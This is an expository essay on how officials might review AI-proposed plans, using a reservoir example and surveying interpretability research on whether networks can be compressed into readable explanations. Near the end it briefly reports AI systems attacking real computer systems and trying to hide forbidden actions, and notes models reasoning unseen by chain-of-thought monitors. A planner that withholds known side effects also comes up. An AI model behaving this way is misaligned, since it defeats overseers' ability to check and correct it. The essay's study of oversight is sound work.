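A reviewer might not need to know each step of a plan to be confident in its result. Arbital's article *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all of its moves. Yet the stronger the program was, the more confident they could be that it would win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* discusses how someone can become more sure of the outcome while becoming less sure of the actions.

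Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible moves. An official seldom knows as much about how a trained network works.

Chess results are also unusually easy to judge, because the rules define a win and nobody minds how many pawns the computer sacrifices to get one. But an official who approved new electricity rules because the AI was sure to prevent blackouts might object strongly if it did so by making electricity too expensive for poor households.

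### Three plans for a reservoir

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running a reservoir, and an official has to approve it. The reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water, and nobody can forecast the rain months ahead.

The AI might propose lowering the reservoir to 55 million cubic metres before each wet season. The largest flood on record brought in 40 million, so a repeat would raise the water to only 95 million. The AI may have simulated thousands of wet seasons to choose this level, but the official can check the result by adding two numbers. The plan depends only on how much rain could come at once, not on when it comes. The official should question that amount, because a flood of 50 million would overflow the dam. The addition also doesn't show that 55 million is the best level, and if the wet season is dry, the city will be short of water.

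Not every predictable plan has such a short explanation, as the 549-move win in the chess tablebases shows.

Now suppose the AI proposes to keep the reservoir close to 80 million cubic metres all year. Every hour, the gates release as much water as flowed in during the previous hour, plus a tenth of any excess over 80 million or minus a tenth of any shortfall. If e is the excess, then an hour later it is

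0.9e + (this hour's inflow − last hour's inflow)

Suppose the inflow never changes by more than 0.1 million from one hour to the next. An excess of 1 million then can't grow, because the correction is a tenth of the excess, or 0.1 million, which cancels the largest possible change. The same goes for a shortfall. If the reservoir starts at 80 million, it will therefore stay between 79 and 81 million as long as the gates can release the required amount.

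This plan involves 8,760 gate settings a year, which neither the AI nor the official can list in advance. The official therefore has to approve a rule instead of a series of actions, which means checking the target, the assumption about the inflow, and what happens if a gate jams or a sensor fails.

Controlling one thing can make another less predictable, so the official should ask about the effects downstream as well as the water level. The reservoir stays level only because the gates pass all the variation to the river below. When a flood arrives, it reaches the towns downstream about an hour later. A cap on releases would protect the towns, but then a large enough flood would push the reservoir above 81 million.

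Other side effects may be unknown to both the AI and the official. Suppose the AI's reward depends only on electricity, water supply and flood damage. The gates release cold water from the bottom of the reservoir, which stops fish from breeding downstream. Nothing in the reward depends on the water's temperature, so a value-equivalent model can leave it out. If the official asks about the fish, the AI has no forecast to give, and someone would have to study the river.

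*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents ignoring whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage of such models, and it does help with the task itself. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared two models whose total prediction errors differed by only 1%. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors concerned irrelevant details, and 37% of the time with the model that made errors about things like the agent's own position. But which details were relevant depended on the task. In a second task, a colour that had been irrelevant determined which of two goals the agent should reach, and the other goal became a hazard.

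The official could get the AI to model the fish by including them in its reward, but only after somebody had thought of them. The official and the AI are most likely to miss the same thing when the AI has been trained for a single job. A planner built on a large language model has probably learned that cold water from dams can harm fish, even if its reward doesn't include them. It would then have information that the official might lack, and might not report it unless the official asked.

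## Have accurate models proved small enough to review?

A planner that ignores the fish below the dam would be less worrying if the official had a usable description of what its network has learned. Researchers have tried to write such descriptions for networks that predict orbits, name the largest of four numbers, play chess and answer questions in English. So far they have had the most success with very small networks and small parts of large ones.

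Success can mean three different things in these studies. For the AI that forecasts how electricity rules will turn out, researchers could write a short description of the whole model that gives its forecast for any set of rules. They could briefly explain how the model reached a single forecast, the one for the rules the official is reviewing. Or they could improve the official's judgement, which they would show by finding that officials who read the explanation approve better rules than officials who don't.

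A model can be small enough to review without helping the reviewer predict its results. Eight bits fully specify Rule 30, for example, but reading them doesn't help anyone foresee the billionth cell. An accurate explanation of one forecast may not show what the network would predict if the official changed a single clause. An explanation could also make officials more confident without making them right more often.

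### Newton's law, found and not found

The clearest success is *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), in which Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data about the paths of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The network represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link, and one part of it computes the force along each link. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to this part alone. Given forces of 36, 9 and 4 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the search would soon find 36/r². For the real network, it found a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

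Much of the result depended on the network's design. Lemos and colleagues built in forces that act between pairs of bodies and Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the network mainly had to learn the force law and the masses. They also knew which part of the network to examine.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a foundation model, a more general kind of network that people train on a large body of data and later adapt to other tasks. Theirs learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. They then gave it a few examples of the force on a planet and examined how it predicted the rest. If its path predictions had rested on Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough for it to get the other forces right. But the model showed no bias towards Newtonian mechanics, and symbolic regression on the forces it predicted produced a nonsensical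 law.

As Flint's example of the planet-watchers suggested, accurate forecasts don't show that a network contains Newton's laws. A planet nearly retraces the same ellipse, so a record of one orbit is a good guide to the next, even without a force law. The law matters for new tasks, such as building Flint's rocket. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on their test did better when adapted to new tasks that rely on the same physics. An official should therefore worry most about a network like this when the proposed rules would put the market in conditions it has never been in.

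Newton's law still describes the orbits compactly, but the network didn't reduce to it. The network may reduce to some other short description that nobody has tried, and by Chaitin's theorem nobody could prove that a large network has none. For planets, a reviewer can set the network aside and use Newton's law. Nobody has a law like that for electricity prices, so an unreadable network might be the only accurate model available.

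### Addition by rules of thumb

Few subjects compress as well as addition, which requires knowing only the sums of single digits and how to carry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models do arithmetic and found no such compact method. The models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern and raise the probability of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, favoured results from 4 to 6.

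Rules like this can combine to give exact answers. For 47 + 38, one group of neurons might favour results in the eighties and another might favour results that end in 5, and only 85 satisfies both.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku split addition between pathways in a similar way. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one the researchers observed in the network.

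A reviewer who knows how to add can catch a wrong sum without understanding the network. But knowing the schoolbook method doesn't help the reviewer predict where the network will go wrong, because the network's mistakes come from gaps between its rules of thumb. An official who trusted a planner because its stated method was sound would be wrongly assuming that the method predicts the planner's mistakes.

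### From an explanation to a proof

It is hard to know how much of a network an explanation has missed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues devised a strict test that uses the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and guarantees nearly all of the network's real accuracy.

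They chose a task small enough to check by brute force. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. It is a transformer with a single layer and 8,320 parameters, and there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. They then proceeded like this:

1. They took one network apart and found that it pays the most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 63, 60, 60 and 60, the 63 gets 93% of the attention. If it is 63, 62, 62 and 62, the 63 gets only 53%, but that is still more than the other three together. Measurements on all 151 networks fitted the same explanation.
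2. They wrote programs that use the explanation to calculate an accuracy that a given network is certain to reach. They counted the length of a proof as roughly the number of operations that such a program carries out.
3. Wherever the explanation left part of the network uncovered, the program had to assume the worst, as if that part always took the value most damaging to the answer.
4. They tried 102 proof strategies on every network and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

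| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation, with cheaper estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using the network's division into paths cuts the work of the proof about four-million-fold and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers that accuracy by another 25 points.

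The last two rows differ because of how worst cases add up. For example, one part of a network might add 10 points to the right answer when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. A proof that assumes the worst case for each part separately can't show that they add anything, but someone who knows how the parts fit together can prove that they add 10.

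Gross and colleagues often didn't know how the network's parts worked together. The network has to represent 64 possible numbers with only 32 internal values, and they couldn't explain how it still copies the numbers correctly, so the proofs had to work through the copying in full. The problem was worse in the calculation that decides where the network attends, which multiplies four tables of numbers together. Each table is close to a simple pattern plus a small remainder. Because they couldn't explain how the remainders combine, the proof had to allow for the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and made the resulting guarantee worthless.

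They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network can be reliable even when no short argument would prove it.

Unexplained errors are a bigger obstacle to a guarantee than to ordinary confidence. A hundred unexplained errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for arguments about typical cases. An official might reasonably accept such an argument, unless the planner could have arranged for the errors to have the same sign.

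*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of networks, cites two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Scaling the method to a large language model would be very hard, because a 100-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, and errors can compound with each added layer. Researchers who work on large models have mostly tested their explanations by experiment instead.

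### A short description for every neuron

In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of individual neurons in language models, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so several concepts have to share a neuron.

Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the explanation was wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames flawed older designs and weak tools. He treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative responses as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as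 one job and on how many weak responses are included.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only a description, a second model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

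These results are probably the most encouraging so far for anyone who hopes to read a large model. At ten words per neuron, a description of a network with 1.5 million neurons would be 15 million words long, which the full-time reader imagined earlier could finish in six months.

But a description of each neuron doesn't reveal what the network will do, just as job descriptions for every employee don't reveal what a company will do next. The official would still have to work out how the neurons interact when the network considers a particular set of rules. If 7.8% of 1.5 million neurons mattered for each word of the forecast, that would be 117,000 neurons per word. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, so the error could still be large in rare cases such as a blackout. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the commenter testingthewaters says that nobody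 outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

### Tracing a single answer

For one decision, the official may need only an account of how the network reached one forecast. The most detailed accounts of this kind are Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. To make one, researchers:

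1. Train a substitute for the network's neurons out of "features", which often correspond to concepts people recognise. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. Run a single prompt, note which features become active, and calculate how strongly each one influences the others and the answer.
3. Discard features and connections with little influence, and group similar features together.
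4. Test the resulting diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original network.

In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An official could easily follow this explanation, and the experiment is good evidence that the network does take the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

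Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded the easy cases. The researchers can correct the mismatch on any one prompt by adding error terms, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graphs also take the network's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

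Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Someone who spent five seconds on each of 20,000 connections would need 28 hours to review the explanation of one word. To make the diagrams that people read, someone simplifies the graph further by hand and decides what to leave out.

Longer texts make the problem worse. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in the June issue of *Circuits Updates* that even a short conversation can involve thousands to millions of feature activations. They tried averaging the network's activity over a whole turn before looking for features. In one test, the model had to name the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. Features for individual words mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which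 is what a reviewer would want to know.

Averaging also loses detail. Der and colleagues had a language model use features to pick out the right turn from ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with word-by-word ones. Yet it chose the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of the turn. A reviewer looking for one wrong figure in a long forecast might prefer the longer, word-by-word list.

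Another approach is to read the concepts a network represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October issue of *Circuits Updates*, report an improved tool for this, the J++ lens, which more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. If the lens showed "collusion" while the planner was forecasting prices, the official would know to ask about it, but the lens wouldn't show how the idea affected the forecast.

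The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to read the reasoning it writes out first. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, are better at reasoning without writing it down, which makes the written reasoning a less dependable summary.

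### What the laboratories now aim for

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could work on directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into readable parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

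Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people need ways to monitor what happens inside the network.

This change of plan is only weak evidence that whole models can't be compressed. A team may postpone a project because other work is more pressing, and Cammarata has become more optimistic about reading networks over roughly the same period. A much shorter version can also be found suddenly, as when the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by a factor of more than 200 within a week. But an official who must review a plan this year can't count on getting a complete and readable account of the planner's model,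 because two of the teams best placed to produce one are mostly working on something else.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people can learn what a network has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, using positions where two versions of it, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at some point along the chosen line, and z⁻ its activity at the same point along a weaker one. A candidate idea is a list of numbers v, with as little in it as possible, such that

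v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point they compared. In other words, v picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

The next two steps left only about one candidate in 57. Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned an idea could pick it up from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them too well. Since the first step tested whether a network could learn the ideas, the 97.6% isn't an estimate of how much lies beyond human understanding.

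Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's own calculations for the same puzzles, and solved a new set. With four puzzles per idea, each test had 12 or 16:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together the players, all rated above 2600, went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement at this level, but the numbers are small. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's help, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

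In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with its bishop, even though a pawn could immediately chase it away, and then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached in the first place. The grandmaster had moved it there directly. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained that the detour was clever because it lured the pawn forward and left a weakness to attack. On new puzzles for the same idea, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

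The training didn't successfully teach another idea, which was to gain space on the board instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in another afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues think the idea may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

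So people can learn at least some of what a superhuman network knows, unlike the long tablebase wins that a grandmaster can only look up. But the grandmasters worked the ideas out from a handful of examples, using decades of experience, rather than from a short description. An official without comparable expertise in electricity markets might learn nothing from similar examples.

The scoring also differed from review, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who learned to copy one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have gained a point, whereas a reviewer has to be able to reject the planner's choice.

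| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lemos and colleagues | Compression of the whole model (its force law) | Newton's law |
| Vafa and colleagues | Compression of the whole model | No sensible force law |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Compression of the model's arithmetic | Many narrow rules |
| Gross and colleagues | Compression of the whole model, with proof | Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees |
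| Tigges and colleagues | Compression of single neurons across many uses | Short, fairly predictive descriptions |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Compression of one use | Useful for about a quarter of prompts |
| Der and colleagues | Compression of one use, with a language model as judge | Shorter descriptions, less detail |
| Schut and colleagues | Human performance after seeing examples | 11 more puzzles solved out of 52 |

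None of these studies asked people to approve or reject a plan. A direct test would give officials a mix of sound and flawed plans, show half of the officials the planner's explanation, and count how many flawed plans each group approved.
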